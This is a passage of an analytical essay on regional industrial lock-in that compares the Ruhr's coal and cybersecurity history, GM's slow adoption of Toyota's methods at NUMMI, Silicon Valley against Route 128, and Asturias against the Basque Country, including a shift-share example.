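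From 2000 the state funded fields in which each area was already strong, and critics objected that this partly favoured existing industries again. A region that builds only on its old skills can change a lot and still stay close to its old path.

### Cybersecurity in Bochum

Bochum's cybersecurity cluster began with almost no connection to coal or steel. Butzin and Flögel, who interviewed 53 people from 44 organisations about its history, trace it to a chance meeting between Horst Görtz, a successful cybersecurity entrepreneur, and the head of internationalisation at the Ruhr University. Görtz was looking for a university that would combine an undergraduate course in cybersecurity with advanced research and support for new companies.

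The rector liked the idea at once. The university had no computer science department until 2021, so the new institute went to the electrical engineering faculty. Görtz gave 20 million Deutschmarks (about €10 million) for four professorships, a first start-up, a network organisation and a building. The Horst Görtz Institute opened in 2002. Nobody had done much planning, and the first professors had a great deal of freedom. By chance, they were keen on starting companies and had chosen a field that was about to grow very fast.

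The institute now takes about 250 new students and produces about one new company a year. Three early start-ups attracted large buyers. Google bought one, zynamics, and moved it to Zurich. Bosch bought another, ESCRYPT, and kept it in Bochum. Bosch also decided to put its entire cybersecurity business there, partly because the city had so many graduates in the subject. One of ESCRYPT's founders later helped run a fund that invests in cybersecurity start-ups. By 2020 the Ruhr had 80 cybersecurity companies, most of them with fewer than 50 employees.

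Many of these organisations are gathering on the 70-hectare site of the old Opel factory, where the developers sold 73% of the space within seven years. The land was still valuable to newcomers after its owner gave it up.

The cluster does much better in research than in jobs. In a worldwide ranking of research output in computer security and cryptography, the Görtz Institute came 9th and a newer Max Planck institute in Bochum came 29th. But private cybersecurity firms provided only 0.39% of jobs in the Ruhr in 2020, against 0.47% in Germany and 1.35% in the Munich area. Jobs in the field had grown by 61% in the Ruhr since 2008, compared with 72% nationally. These employment figures measure information technology in general, so they may hide some of Bochum's specialisation. Still, a few thousand jobs for graduates do not make up for the loss of more than 400,000 in mining. Most of the people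 interviewed worked in the cluster or promoted it, which is a reason to trust them more on how it began than on how much it has done for the region.

Butzin and Flögel use the case to argue against the popular policy of having universities in struggling regions serve local firms and communities. They worry that such a university will adapt too closely to its surroundings and lose the ability to start anything new. This is Grabher's trade-off between adaptation and adaptability, applied to universities. The Ruhr University was useful 40 years after its founding in 1962 because its faculty had room for computer security, a subject that it wasn't founded to work on and that no local industry had asked for.

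The case shows that an old coal region can produce an industry unrelated to its past, but chance played such a large part that it is a poor guide to how often other regions can expect this. A donor might have met someone from a different university, and the field might have stayed small. The cluster had some local roots too, since Dortmund had a computer science department from 1972 and a Bochum company, G Data, was selling anti-virus software in the 1980s. It has also needed large amounts of public research money ever since.

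### Other explanations for the decline

The Ruhr's mines closed because they could not compete at world prices. Even with no coal lobby and more open-minded managers, the region's coal would still have cost more than American coal, so the closures alone are not evidence of lock-in. Lock-in might explain why so few other industries developed in the region before the mines closed.

Goch reports that the industries holding the Ruhr back were growing, or at least keeping their workers, in other regions. Other industries in the Ruhr also grew more slowly than the national average, which Goch attributes to their connections with coal and steel. This fits Grabher's account of suppliers who could not find new markets, but it also fits a simpler explanation, in which a local machine builder loses orders because its best customer is shrinking. Regional job figures are not enough to tell the two apart,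 because they do not show whether the machine builder then looked for other customers.

National energy policy explains part of the delay. West German governments valued domestic coal because it reduced the country's dependence on imported energy, especially during the oil crises of the 1970s. Consistent with this, the table above shows that sales to power stations more than doubled between 1957 and 1990, even though coal output fell by more than half. The Ruhr's politicians lobbied for coal, but the national government had its own reasons to support it, so the lock-in was partly national. The oil crises also gave people in the region some reason to hope. After the price of oil jumped, it was not obviously a mistake to expect coal to recover.

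A third objection is that the slow exit was worth having. Goch regards the Ruhr as a qualified success and credits mainly the close ties between companies, unions and government. These groups had learned to cooperate after the war, when coal and steel companies gave their workers a formal share in decisions. Because they could agree on early retirement, retraining and transfers, none of the core workers in mining and steel were simply laid off. Dahlbeck and colleagues agree that the Ruhr avoided most of the social damage seen in British mining regions. The German trade union federation (DGB) argues in its *Thesenpapier Ruhrgebiet* that without massive state intervention the region would not have coped even as well as it has. The unions are partly judging their own work, since they took part in these decisions, but Dahlbeck and colleagues had no such stake and reach a similar view of the social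 results.

Grabher and Goch describe the same ties, but in Grabher's account they kept people in the region from seeing the need for change and acting on it, while in Goch's they let the region change without a disaster. Both can be right, since the ties may have delayed change and also made it gentler when it came. The Ruhr supports Hassink's earlier warning against assuming any fixed relationship between a type of network and economic success.

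Dahlbeck and colleagues call the financial cost of the slow exit enormous and say that the policy blocked diversification for a long time. By 2000, about a third of workers were in industry in both the Ruhr and Germany as a whole, but unemployment was 12.2% in the Ruhr and 8.1% nationally. In 1970 the two unemployment rates had been nearly equal.

In the southern Ruhr, mines began to close in the late 1950s and the first universities opened in the 1960s. The north kept its mines longer and now has some of the poorest cities in Germany. The south had both earlier closures and the universities, so the effect of one cannot be separated from the effect of the other.

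The case for harmful lock-in under Liebowitz and Margolis's strict test is strongest on land. It may not have been possible to close the mines quickly and keep every miner on a decent income. But a government could have paid for early retirement and still made mining companies sell their unused sites, because protecting the workers did not depend on keeping land empty. Unlike in most accounts of lock-in, we can identify both the better option and who blocked it. The strength of the case still depends on how many firms asked for sites and went elsewhere, since a refusal to sell does little harm if no one wants to buy.

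### Beliefs or interests

Grabher's cognitive and political mechanisms often predict the same behaviour. Suppose a steel manager in 1975 tells the state government that demand will soon recover. The manager may believe it, but may also know that governments are readier to support an industry with a future, which is a good reason to say it regardless of belief. A union leader who wants to save jobs could make the same claim for the same reasons.

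Companies that expanded their steelworks in the early 1970s risked money on their forecast, which suggests more strongly than a statement would that they believed it. This evidence is weaker where the state shared the cost. Refusing to sell land for fear of losing skilled workers looks like self-interest, but it also makes more sense if managers thought the industry would last, because a company only worries about losing workers it expects to need.

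The timing of events is better evidence of what kept the mines open. Policymakers had stopped expecting coal and steel to recover by the mid-1980s, but the coal group in the state parliament lasted until 2005 and the last mine until 2018. If mistaken belief had been the main cause, support should have collapsed soon after the mid-1980s. Interests and a sense of duty towards the miners were evidently enough to sustain it for those three decades. The timing is weaker evidence about the years before 1985, when belief and interest both favoured keeping the mines open.

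It is also doubtful that the mistaken beliefs were specific to the Ruhr. In 1958 people outside the Ruhr's networks generally assumed that Germany would need more coal too, so it is hard to blame those networks for the error. Similarly, if steelmakers in other countries expanded at the same time on the same forecast, the ties among the Ruhr's managers explain very little about why they were wrong.

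A single case study cannot settle this. It would help to compare companies' private predictions with what they told the government, since a gap would suggest that interests shaped their public claims. Forecasts from steel regions with looser ties would also help. The Ruhr evidence alone supports the functional and political mechanisms well, because they rest on what firms and governments visibly did. The cognitive mechanism is plausible, but it depends on what people thought, and most people in the Ruhr who thought steel would recover also needed it to, which makes their beliefs hard to separate from their interests.

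## Detroit's carmakers and Japanese competition

Detroit offers better evidence than the Ruhr on whether shared beliefs can hold an industry back, because in 1984 a closed General Motors (GM) factory in California reopened under Toyota's management, and no closed Ruhr steelworks was ever reopened under foreign managers. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) recounts how GM, the largest of Detroit's carmakers, fell from 46% of the American market in 1980 to 20% in 2009, when it went bankrupt. For most of those years, GM's managers could visit the California factory, where Toyota employed former GM workers and built better cars than GM did.

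### How the industry came to Detroit

Sixty-nine firms began making cars in the United States between 1895 and 1900, none of them in Detroit. Olds Motor Works was the first to produce there, in 1901. By 1915, firms in the Detroit area made 13 of the country's 15 leading makes. To find out why, Klepper traced the origins of all 725 firms that entered the industry up to 1966 (*The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, 2001).

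Klepper attributes the clustering of carmakers around Detroit to four very successful early firms, Olds, Buick, Cadillac and Ford, which happened to be in the area and whose employees left to start their own firms. The four had 22 spinoffs, and another 19 firms descended from those. Founders mostly started firms where they already lived. Of the 54 spinoffs that first located in the Detroit area, 50 had founders who came from a carmaker there. Detroit attracted rather few other new firms.

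This differs from Arthur's account of location, in which every firm gains from having others nearby. No inexperienced firm in the Detroit area survived as a carmaker for more than ten years, though some did elsewhere. If Detroit's suppliers and skilled workers had helped every firm, inexperienced ones should have lasted longer there. Spinoffs did unusually well in Detroit, which suggests that they succeeded because of what their founders had learned at their old employers.

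The number of American carmakers peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to 9 by 1941. Klepper explains the fall with a model in which research is more profitable for large firms. For example, an improvement that saves $10 a car is worth $1 million a year to a firm making 100,000 cars but only $10,000 to a firm making 1,000. If it costs $50,000 to develop, the small firm does not pay for it. Large firms therefore keep cutting their costs, prices fall, and eventually a new firm cannot enter at a profit. Ford and GM made 38% of American cars in 1911. After 1930 they and Chrysler, also based in Detroit, made over 80%.

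In *Scaling Production*, Pillai disputes the importance of spinoffs. Klepper relied mainly on how long firms survived, while Pillai also looks at how many cars they made, and doubts that some of the key spinoffs were spinoffs at all. Pillai argues that Detroit led the industry by 1903 and was its undisputed centre by 1910 because several firms there had worked out how to manufacture cars by selling them and learning from the results. The dates are a problem for Klepper, because most of the spinoffs in the data entered in 1910 or later. They could not have caused Detroit's lead, though they could still explain how Detroit kept it.

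Klepper (2007) later argued in *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital* that employees founded these firms because they disagreed with their employers. If so, the shakeout may also have made it harder for employees to test ideas their employers rejected. In 1908, an engineer who thought the boss was wrong could start a rival company and perhaps prove it. Only 15 firms entered the industry between 1923 and 1966, so for most of that period someone with the same complaint had to win the argument inside one of the big three or give up.

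### What Detroit's managers believed

Managers who stayed with these companies led insular lives. Indie Auto's *‘Detroit Mind’ led to collapse of U.S. automakers* (2018) quotes an observer who told the writer Yates in the early 1980s that becoming a car executive was "like entering the priesthood". The company sold executives' houses when they moved, invested their incomes and got them into the right clubs. It also gave them a new car every few thousand miles, so they had little chance to learn what it was like to own one of their cars after five years.

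Detroit's managers commonly believed that Americans would always want larger, more powerful and more striking cars. Toyota and Honda sold smaller, plainer, well-made ones. According to accounts that Helper and Henderson collected, Detroit's managers attributed Toyota and Honda's success to the odd tastes of people on the East and West coasts. They had some reason to think the problem would pass, because Detroit had answered one wave of imports with compact cars in 1959. But by 2000 GM's cars sold for $3,000 less on average than Toyotas or Hondas of similar size and equipment, so buyers were paying for something other than size or looks.

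Managers also doubted that small cars could make money. In a Lean Enterprise Institute account, a trainer who worked on GM's joint venture with Toyota recalls that GM did not know how to build one profitably. The usual explanation for Japan's success was low wages, which was partly true. A US Commerce Department official estimated, in figures reprinted by the National Academies, that car industry pay and benefits in 1979 were $6.85 an hour in Japan and $13.72 in the United States. That gave Japanese firms a labour cost advantage of $860 a car, or about $560 after shipping and other differences.

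The official had assumed that Japanese and American workers were about equally productive, and the figures imply roughly 125 hours of work per car in both countries. If Japanese firms needed only 100 hours, their labour cost advantage would have been about $1,030 per car. Toyota and Nissan seem to have matched or passed American productivity by the late 1960s, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Manufacturing Innovation*, even though they made far fewer cars. An executive who attributed the Japanese cost advantage entirely to wages would have had no reason to ask how Toyota and Nissan became so productive.

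In Detroit's factories, workers built the cars, inspectors looked for faults at the end of the line, and repairers fixed them. Better quality therefore meant paying for more inspectors and more repairs. Toyota had workers deal with each fault where it arose and trace its cause so that it would not happen again, which reduced both faults and repair work. When GM's managers saw figures showing that Toyota was ahead on both productivity and quality, some claimed the figures were wrong or misleading.

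A fourth belief was that workers did not need to understand more than their own task. On a GM line in the 1960s and 1970s, a worker might put in the same few bolts every 60 seconds for eight hours or more. Improving the process was the engineers' job. Toyota prescribed each movement even more closely, down to which hand should pick up a bolt, but it trained each worker to do six to eight jobs and expected workers to suggest improvements to them. GM managers who accepted that Toyota was doing something different often thought the difference was its equipment. A vice president ordered one manager to photograph every square inch of the Toyota-run plant and make a GM plant look the same.

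GM applied the same division of knowledge to its suppliers. A senior purchasing manager told Helper in 1993 that GM did not need to understand the technologies its suppliers used, because it could learn what it needed to know from the market. Japanese carmakers instead gave a supplier a part's outside dimensions and the performance they wanted, and let its engineers design the rest.

Much of this evidence comes from journalists and former employees looking back after the decline had begun, when the mistakes were easy to pick out. In GM's annual report for 1970, the president and chairman called for greater efforts on productivity, and The New York Review of Books reported that executives publicly blamed the company's troubles on its workers, the recession and foreign cars. These explanations let the executives avoid blaming themselves, whatever they privately believed. Direct measurements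 of the factories, which began in 1986, are therefore more useful than the recollections.

### The MIT assembly-plant study

In 1986 John Krafcik, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared three car plants. They were a GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan, and New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), the two companies' joint venture in Fremont, California, where he had worked as a quality engineer. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) made the results famous.

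| | GM Framingham | Toyota Takaoka | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly hours per car, adjusted | 31 | 16 | 19 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | 135 | 45 | 45 |
| Floor space per car (square feet a year) | 8.1 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Stock of parts | 2 weeks | 2 hours | 2 days |

*The International Assembly Plant Study* (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012) explains how the researchers compared hours worked fairly across plants. Because some plants make parts that others buy in, the researchers counted only the hours spent on a standard set of tasks. They also adjusted for the size of the car, its options and the number of welds. They included the hours of salaried staff as well as line workers, and left out absent workers. For defects, they used a survey of people who had owned their cars for three months, and counted only faults that an assembly plant could control, such as water leaks and bad paint.

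At Framingham, the researchers saw workers struggling to attach parts that did not fit and throwing the worst ones away. The end of the line was full of finished cars waiting for repair. Takaoka had almost no repair area. Any worker there could stop the line by pulling a cord, but the line rarely stopped because workers had already dealt with the causes of most problems. When the researchers asked how many days' stock of parts the plant held, a Toyota manager politely asked whether there was a translation error and they meant minutes.

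Framingham's senior managers had already heard about NUMMI. After visiting, one thought it must have secret repair areas and parts stocks, because he had seen too little of either for a real plant. Another said NUMMI built cars just as Framingham did. This is some of the best evidence for cognitive lock-in in any of these cases. The first manager had seen the plant himself but explained away what he saw because it did not fit his idea of a car factory. GM closed Framingham in 1989.

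The comparison with Framingham exaggerates the general gap because Framingham was the worst American-owned plant in the study. When the researchers extended the study to 70 plants in 1989 and 1990, American-owned plants in North America averaged 24.9 hours a car, and Japanese plants in Japan averaged 16.8. The worst Japanese plant took 25.9 hours, slightly more than the American average. MacDuffie and Pil point out that measurement errors of 10% or 20% would still leave a large gap between the averages.

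Differences in design are a more serious problem, because some cars are easier to put together than others and the researchers had no good way to adjust for this in final assembly. The 1990 book's measure of ease of assembly was based on companies' reputations among a small group of carmakers, and MacDuffie and Pil concede that it was hardly valid for a particular car at a particular plant. Toyota had the best reputation for designs that were easy to build, so some of its factories' lead probably came from the design of its cars.

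In the larger survey, the researchers also found almost no relationship between productivity and quality across all the plants, which is evidence against the belief that quality costs more. At one German luxury-car plant, about a third of the assembly effort went into correcting faults at the end. Its managers and workers saw this work as craftsmanship and took pride in it.

European-owned plants in Europe averaged 35.3 hours a car, much worse than the American ones. This weakens any explanation based on Detroit itself, since executives in Germany and France did not belong to Detroit's clubs. It seems more likely that carmakers on both sides of the Atlantic shared ideas about mass production, and that Detroit's close-knit social life reinforced those ideas there without being their source.

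### NUMMI as a near-experiment

GM's Fremont plant had some of the worst productivity and quality in the company when it closed in 1982. About a quarter of its workers were absent on a typical day, and over 700 formal union complaints were unresolved. GM and Toyota agreed to reopen it, with Toyota designing the cars and running the factory and GM selling most of the output. GM wanted a good small car and a chance to see Toyota's methods, while Toyota wanted to learn how to work with American suppliers and a unionised American workforce.

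Paul Adler, a management researcher, interviewed workers, managers and union officials at NUMMI. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler 1992) reports that about 85% of the first 2,200 hourly workers came from the old plant, along with the entire union leadership. In unadjusted figures, the old plant took 43.1 hours to build a car in 1978, and NUMMI took 20.8 in 1986. Absence fell to about 3%, and workers filed only about 30 complaints in the first four years.

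The result rules out several popular explanations for GM's problems. NUMMI had the same union, paid American wages, and mostly employed former GM workers. It was also less automated than a typical GM plant making similar cars. Meanwhile, GM spent over $45 billion on automation and acquisitions between 1980 and 1985, more than the combined market value of Toyota and Honda.

Several things changed at once, so it was still not a clean experiment. The plant had been closed for two years, and 40% of the workers who lost their jobs were still unemployed at the end of 1983. Some workers told Adler that fear of another closure kept people disciplined. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, accepted that the closure had made workers more receptive, but said that many other plants had closed and reopened without improving like this one, because their management had carried on as before.

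Selection may also have helped, since applicants went through three days of tests and the most difficult of the old workers may not have applied or passed. But the union had a say in hiring, and NUMMI took back well-known militants. Adler thinks those who never applied had probably found other good jobs, which would make the people who returned no better than average.

The change of car is harder to dismiss as a reason for NUMMI's lead over Framingham. NUMMI built a version of the Toyota Corolla, whose production problems Toyota had mostly solved already. NUMMI performed almost as well as Takaoka, which shows that American workers could build that car almost as well as Japanese workers could. But its lead over Framingham combines the effects of Toyota's management and Toyota's design. GM lacked both, so separating these effects matters less for judging GM than for deciding what it should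 have copied.

NUMMI also did not show that small cars were profitable. Its first car, the Chevrolet Nova, sold slowly. The plant ran at 58.6% of capacity in 1988 and had still not broken even in 1991. Detroit's managers were wrong about what American workers could do, but they had some reason to doubt that small cars would be profitable.

Low sales tested Toyota's promise to avoid layoffs. In 1987 the plant had 264 more workers than it needed. Managers assigned 100 of them to prepare for a new model and improve the factory, and used the rest of the surplus to rotate the whole workforce through training. Workers had given up GM's generous unemployment benefits in exchange for the promise, so breaking it would have been costly to them. Everyone Adler spoke to agreed that they worked harder than at the old plant. Critics in the union called the system "management by stress", but even they generally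 preferred it to the old one.

### Why GM was slow to copy Toyota

GM took more than 20 years to adopt most of what Toyota did at NUMMI. Helper and Henderson think that denial explains much of the 1970s and 1980s but very little of the 1990s, when GM had decided to change and still could not. They argue that it struggled because Toyota's methods depended on relational contracts, which are understandings about good conduct that nobody can write down fully in advance or prove in court afterwards. People keep to them because they value the future relationship more than what they could gain by cheating today.

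For example, workers can pull a cord to stop the line. Stopping production of a popular car can cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit, and no rule book can list every fault that justifies it. Managers therefore have to trust workers not to pull the cord for a rest, and workers have to trust managers not to punish them for pulling it. A worker who finds a way to do a job with fewer people will also keep quiet about it if a colleague is likely to be dismissed as a result.

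A manager could always gain something by breaking such an understanding. Suppose that workers' suggestions save a plant $1 million a year, and that sacking the people whose jobs become redundant would bring in another $3 million once but end the suggestions. A manager who expects to run the plant for ten years does better by keeping the workers, but one whose bosses look only at this year's figures does better by sacking them. GM judged its managers mainly on short-term financial results, so workers had good reason to doubt managers' promises.

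GM's history made this worse. In 1984 it proposed teamwork and joint problem-solving to the union, but a leaked memo then suggested that it planned to use the new contract to cut jobs. At a GM parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, which Helper visited in 1990, managers asked workers for suggestions and trained them to chart quality. The workers produced many suggestions and charts, but nobody was assigned to read them. The workers felt betrayed and soon went back to their old habits.

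GM's managers also had trouble understanding the system. At some plants, they installed the cord and then shouted at workers who pulled it. Managers at the Van Nuys plant in California introduced some of NUMMI's practices but got much less improvement than NUMMI had, probably because the practices depended on one another. For instance, a plant with only two hours' stock needs suppliers who deliver good parts on time and workers who solve problems quickly.

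The same weakness affected design. GM began planning a new family of mid-sized cars in 1981, with a budget of $7 billion. The manager in charge had no authority over the engineering departments and had to rely on persuasion, but their staff cared more about pleasing their own bosses. The first model reached buyers in 1988, two years late. Honda gave the leader of its new Accord project direct authority over people borrowed from each department. It had brought out two generations of the car by the time GM finished.

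GM then ran short of money, losing nearly $5 billion in North America in 1991, and announced that it would close 21 plants and cut 74,000 jobs. The losses finally convinced most of GM to change, but they also led it to break its suppliers' trust, which the change required. In 1992 its directors replaced the chief executive, and a new purchasing chief made suppliers bid again for all their contracts. Suppliers had rated GM the most cooperative of the three Detroit companies in Helper's 1989 survey, but by 1993 they felt that they could not trust it.

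Practices like Toyota's spread through GM only in the 2000s, and the company went bankrupt in 2009. They spread largely as managers trained at NUMMI and at Saturn, GM's own experimental car division, moved to other plants. Assembly Magazine's *U.S. Automakers Fast Achieving Parity in Efficiency* (2006) reported that the gap between the most and least productive car factories in the United States shrank from 16.56 hours per vehicle in 1998 to 7.33 in 2005.

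This account does not fit easily with Grabher's explanation of the Ruhr, where close and lasting ties between steelworks and suppliers caused functional lock-in. GM kept its suppliers at a distance, with one-year contracts and as many as six to eight firms making the same part. Toyota had much closer ties to its suppliers and was more adaptable. GM's suppliers, like the Ruhr's, made parts to a customer's blueprint and had little reason to employ their own designers. How knowledge is divided between customer and supplier may therefore matter more than how close their relationship is.

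Differences between the Detroit companies also suggest that much of the problem lay within GM. In the 1980s the MIT researchers found real teamwork in Ford plants that still had the old job rules, because workers trusted managers who had tried hard to understand Japanese methods. GM's showcase plants had new team contracts but very little teamwork. Ford's executives belonged to the same cluster as GM's, so a shared local outlook cannot explain why Ford learned faster.

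### Other causes of the decline

The pensions and health care GM owed to retired workers were a burden of about $1,600 a car in 2005, and many people blamed them for the company's decline. But the figure was that high partly because GM had lost so many customers and was spreading the cost over fewer cars. *Relational Contracts & the Decline of General Motors* (Henderson and Helper, 2016) estimates that it would have been about $800 if GM had kept its 1980 market share. Even the full $1,600 is much less than the price gap in 2000, when GM's cars sold for $3,000 less than comparable Toyotas and Hondas.

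Labour relations were bad, but the union was willing to bargain over new methods. Katz, Kochan and Keefe (1987) describe 1987 contracts in which GM and Ford promised not to lay off workers because of new technology, outsourcing or higher productivity. In return, the union agreed to joint committees in each plant to look at teamwork and changes in work practices. The same union represented workers at NUMMI, so its presence alone cannot explain why GM's other plants lagged behind.

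Fuel prices help explain when buyers changed their minds. The oil crisis of 1979 made small cars more attractive at a time when Detroit had few good ones. Managers could not easily have predicted the crisis, and a company that had bet on small cars in 1965 would probably have lost money for years. But fuel prices cannot explain defects such as peeling paint and leaking doors, or why buyers paid more for a Toyota than for a GM car of the same size.

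In 1981, under American pressure, Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States. The limits gave Detroit time to improve but, like the Ruhr's coal subsidies, may also have made improvement less urgent. Protection against imports also helped bring Detroit's strongest competitors into the country, which its supporters had not wanted. Political pressure over imports made it untenable for Toyota to keep simply shipping cars from Japan, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute, and by then Honda and Nissan had already set up in Ohio and Tennessee.

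Of these causes, only the import limits and labour relations could have done much to slow GM's learning, and NUMMI shows that labour relations could be repaired. Under Liebowitz and Margolis's strict test, GM is a stronger case of harmful lock-in than most of the Ruhr cases. A better method existed, researchers had published detailed descriptions of it by 1991, and GM partly owned a factory that used it. The case is still in doubt because nobody knows how much it would have cost GM to win back its workers' trust. Helper and Henderson add that the early denial may have been reasonable, since many threats to a company come to nothing and preparing for all of them is expensive.

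### The firms and the city

Detroit began losing factories and residents while its carmakers were still doing well, so the city's decline should be distinguished from theirs. According to the US census, the city had about 1.85 million people in 1950 and 1.2 million in 1980, so it had lost a third of its population before GM's market share collapsed. Carmakers had been building new factories in the suburbs and in other states, and many residents, most of them white, had also moved to the suburbs.

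GM's failures did much of their damage outside Detroit, in places such as Framingham, Fremont, Van Nuys and Trenton, all hundreds of miles away. The American car industry as a whole did not shrink in step with the Detroit companies, since Japanese firms were opening factories in Ohio, Tennessee and Kentucky. GM's slowness is good evidence that the company was locked in. To show that the Detroit region was also locked in, a researcher would have to identify other industries that could have grown there and explain how the carmakers prevented it, as Grabher did with the Ruhr's unsold land.

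### Chinese electric cars

Detroit's carmakers now face Chinese makers of cheap, well-equipped electric cars. The old pattern of denial is less obvious this time. In 2025 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, publicly called what he had seen of Chinese cars humbling, which a Detroit executive would probably not have said about foreign cars in 1975.

US policy makes the companies' response hard to judge. The United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100% in September 2024, and a federal tax credit for buyers of electric cars ended a year later. With Chinese carmakers shut out and demand weaker, a company could cut back on electric cars at home for sound commercial reasons, whatever its managers believed about the future. Detroit's response in countries where it competes with Chinese carmakers on equal terms would be a fairer test. There is also some reason to worry about the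 tariff itself, since GM was protected from imports in the 1980s and used the time badly.

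## Comparisons of regions that met similar shocks

Thriving clusters also have close ties and shared beliefs, as Hassink objected in 1997, so the histories of the Ruhr and Detroit are not enough to show that these traits caused the decline. Comparing regions can narrow the possible causes. If two regions had the same industry and went through the same crisis, but only one recovered, some other difference between them must be part of the reason.

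### Silicon Valley and Route 128

In the 1970s the leading American centres of electronics were Silicon Valley in California and Route 128 outside Boston. Both had grown out of university research and postwar defence spending, and both ran into a crisis in the early 1980s. Silicon Valley then produced a new wave of computer companies alongside established ones such as Hewlett-Packard, while Route 128 had no such revival at the time.

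In *Regional Advantage*, Saxenian (1996) drew on more than 100 interviews and attributed the difference to how firms in each region were organised. In Silicon Valley, specialised firms bought from one another, and engineers changed jobs often and kept in touch with former colleagues. On Route 128, a few large companies, above all Digital Equipment Corporation, did most things in-house. New firms there had trouble finding skilled people, technology or market information because the large companies kept these to themselves.

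Silicon Valley had more ties between firms than Route 128 did, and it adapted better. Like Toyota, it doesn't fit a simple reading of Grabher in which more ties make a region less able to adapt. The accounts of the Ruhr and Silicon Valley are easier to reconcile if the pattern of ties matters more than their number. A supplier in the Ruhr usually depended on one of four steel groups, while a Silicon Valley firm could have many partners and replace any of them.

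Kenney and von Burg (1999), in *Technology, Entrepreneurship and Path Dependence*, argued that the regions were poorly matched because their main industries used different technologies with different prospects. Silicon Valley specialised in semiconductors, which go into almost every electronic product, so its firms kept finding new customers. Route 128 specialised in minicomputers, which personal computers later replaced. Kenney and von Burg also pointed out that Silicon Valley had been growing faster since the 1960s, well before the crisis. Saxenian rejected their argument, but because the two regions differed in both technology and organisation, comparing them cannot establish which mattered more. The technology explanation also does not explain why Boston's computer makers, who had plenty of engineers, did so little with personal computers.

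Culture is another disputed cause. *The Coevolution of Technologies and Institutions* (2018) treats Silicon Valley's culture as a result of its business as much as a cause. An engineer who sees colleagues leave to start companies and get rich will reasonably conclude that leaving is a good idea. Interviews from the 1990s can't establish whether the culture or the success came first, because they would find a bold, open culture in either case.

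Boston's later history also weakens the case for regional lock-in. Kenney and von Burg date Route 128's slow growth to roughly 1985 to 1995. Compaq bought Digital in 1998, but Greater Boston recovered and is now one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, an industry that relies more on the region's universities and hospitals than on its old computer makers. Saxenian's description of the computer firms still seems right. *Technological change and regional restructuring in Boston's route 128 area* likewise describes a region dominated by large, self-contained firms that relied on their own proprietary technology. The rigidity of those firms did not stop other people in the region from building something else.

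### Asturias and the Basque Country

Valdaliso and colleagues compared two Spanish regions over a longer period. Asturias depended on coal and steel, and the Basque Country on steel and metal goods. Both went through Spain's industrial crisis of 1975 to 1985, and in the 1980s both gained new regional governments with power over industrial policy. From 1978 to 2018, industrial jobs fell by about 60% in Asturias and 38% in the Basque Country.

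| | Asturias | Basque Country |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial jobs, 1978 | 125,858 | 316,777 |
| Industrial jobs, 2018 | 51,073 | 196,194 |
| Change in industrial jobs without mining | −46% | −38% |
| Yearly change in all jobs, 1978–2018 | −0.01% | +0.82% |
| GDP per person in 1970 (Spain = 100) | 102 | 140 |
| GDP per person in 1990 (Spain = 100) | 91 | 112 |
| GDP per person in 2015 (Spain = 100) | 88 | 133 |

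Most of the gap in industrial jobs comes from coal mining, which employed 35,507 people in Asturias in 1978 and hardly anyone in the Basque Country. A separate series in the same paper shows that manufacturing jobs fell at almost the same rate in both regions, by 1.22% a year in Asturias and 1.19% in the Basque Country. The regions were also less alike at the start than their industries suggest, because the Basque Country was already much richer.

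Valdaliso and colleagues used shift-share analysis, a statistical method that splits a region's change in jobs into three parts. The national part is the change the region would have seen if its jobs had grown at the national rate. The industry-mix part is the extra gain or loss from having more of the industries that are growing or shrinking nationally. The regional part is the remainder, which shows whether local industries did better or worse than the same industries elsewhere.

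Suppose a country's jobs grow by 10% overall, while mining jobs fall by 40% and service jobs rise by 20%. One region starts with 1,000 miners and 1,000 service workers. Its mining jobs fall by 50% and its service jobs rise by 15%.

| | Mining | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National part | +100 | +100 | +200 |
| Industry-mix part | −500 | +100 | −400 |
| Regional part | −100 | −50 | −150 |
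| Actual change | −500 | +150 | −350 |

The region lost 350 jobs when it might have gained 200, a shortfall of 550. Its dependence on mining accounts for 400 of those jobs, and only 150 reflect how local industries performed.

Even the regional part depends partly on the mix of jobs, because a poor result in mining lowers it more where there are many miners. The researchers therefore recalculated it as if each region had the national mix. A sixth of all jobs in the imaginary country are in mining, so the region would have had 333 miners and 1,667 service workers, and its regional part would have been about −117. The remaining −33 arises because the region specialised in the industry where it did worst.

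Between 1975 and 1991, the industry mix hurt Asturias and helped the Basque Country, while the regional part of the change in jobs was negative in both. The regional part remained negative in both from 1991 to 2007, but was worse in Asturias. From 2007 to 2019, it was −7.5% in Asturias and +9.2% in the Basque Country, relative to the change in jobs each would have had if it had followed the Spanish trend. The refined calculation also gave consistently worse results for Asturias.

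So Asturias did worse than its industries alone would predict, but the method cannot show why, because the regional part is a remainder that includes everything local, such as bad management or bad roads. The timing is also puzzling. Valdaliso and colleagues place the turning point in the 1980s, but the Basque regional part did not become positive until after 2007. Either the new policies took more than 20 years to affect jobs, or something else helped later. GDP per person fits their account better, since the Basque Country had begun to regain its lead over the rest of Spain by 2000.

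They attribute the difference to who led policy in each region. The Basque government at first supported its old industries, as Asturias did. But it also set up a development agency and research centres and worked closely with private firms, most of them small. Its policies first helped existing industries improve their technology and later supported newer fields such as aeronautics and biosciences. The Basque unions were divided and had less influence than those in Asturias.

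In Asturias, state-owned coal and steel companies, the unions and the regional government allied to protect the old industries. The region's founding statute let its government propose the state's representatives on the boards of state-owned companies there, and leading politicians and union officials got these seats. The people responsible for renewing the economy were thus helping to run the companies that stood to lose from its renewal. Some new employers arrived, including the chemical company DuPont in 1992, but nobody with comparable power was pushing for change. The last subsidised mines closed in 2018 because of European Union rules.

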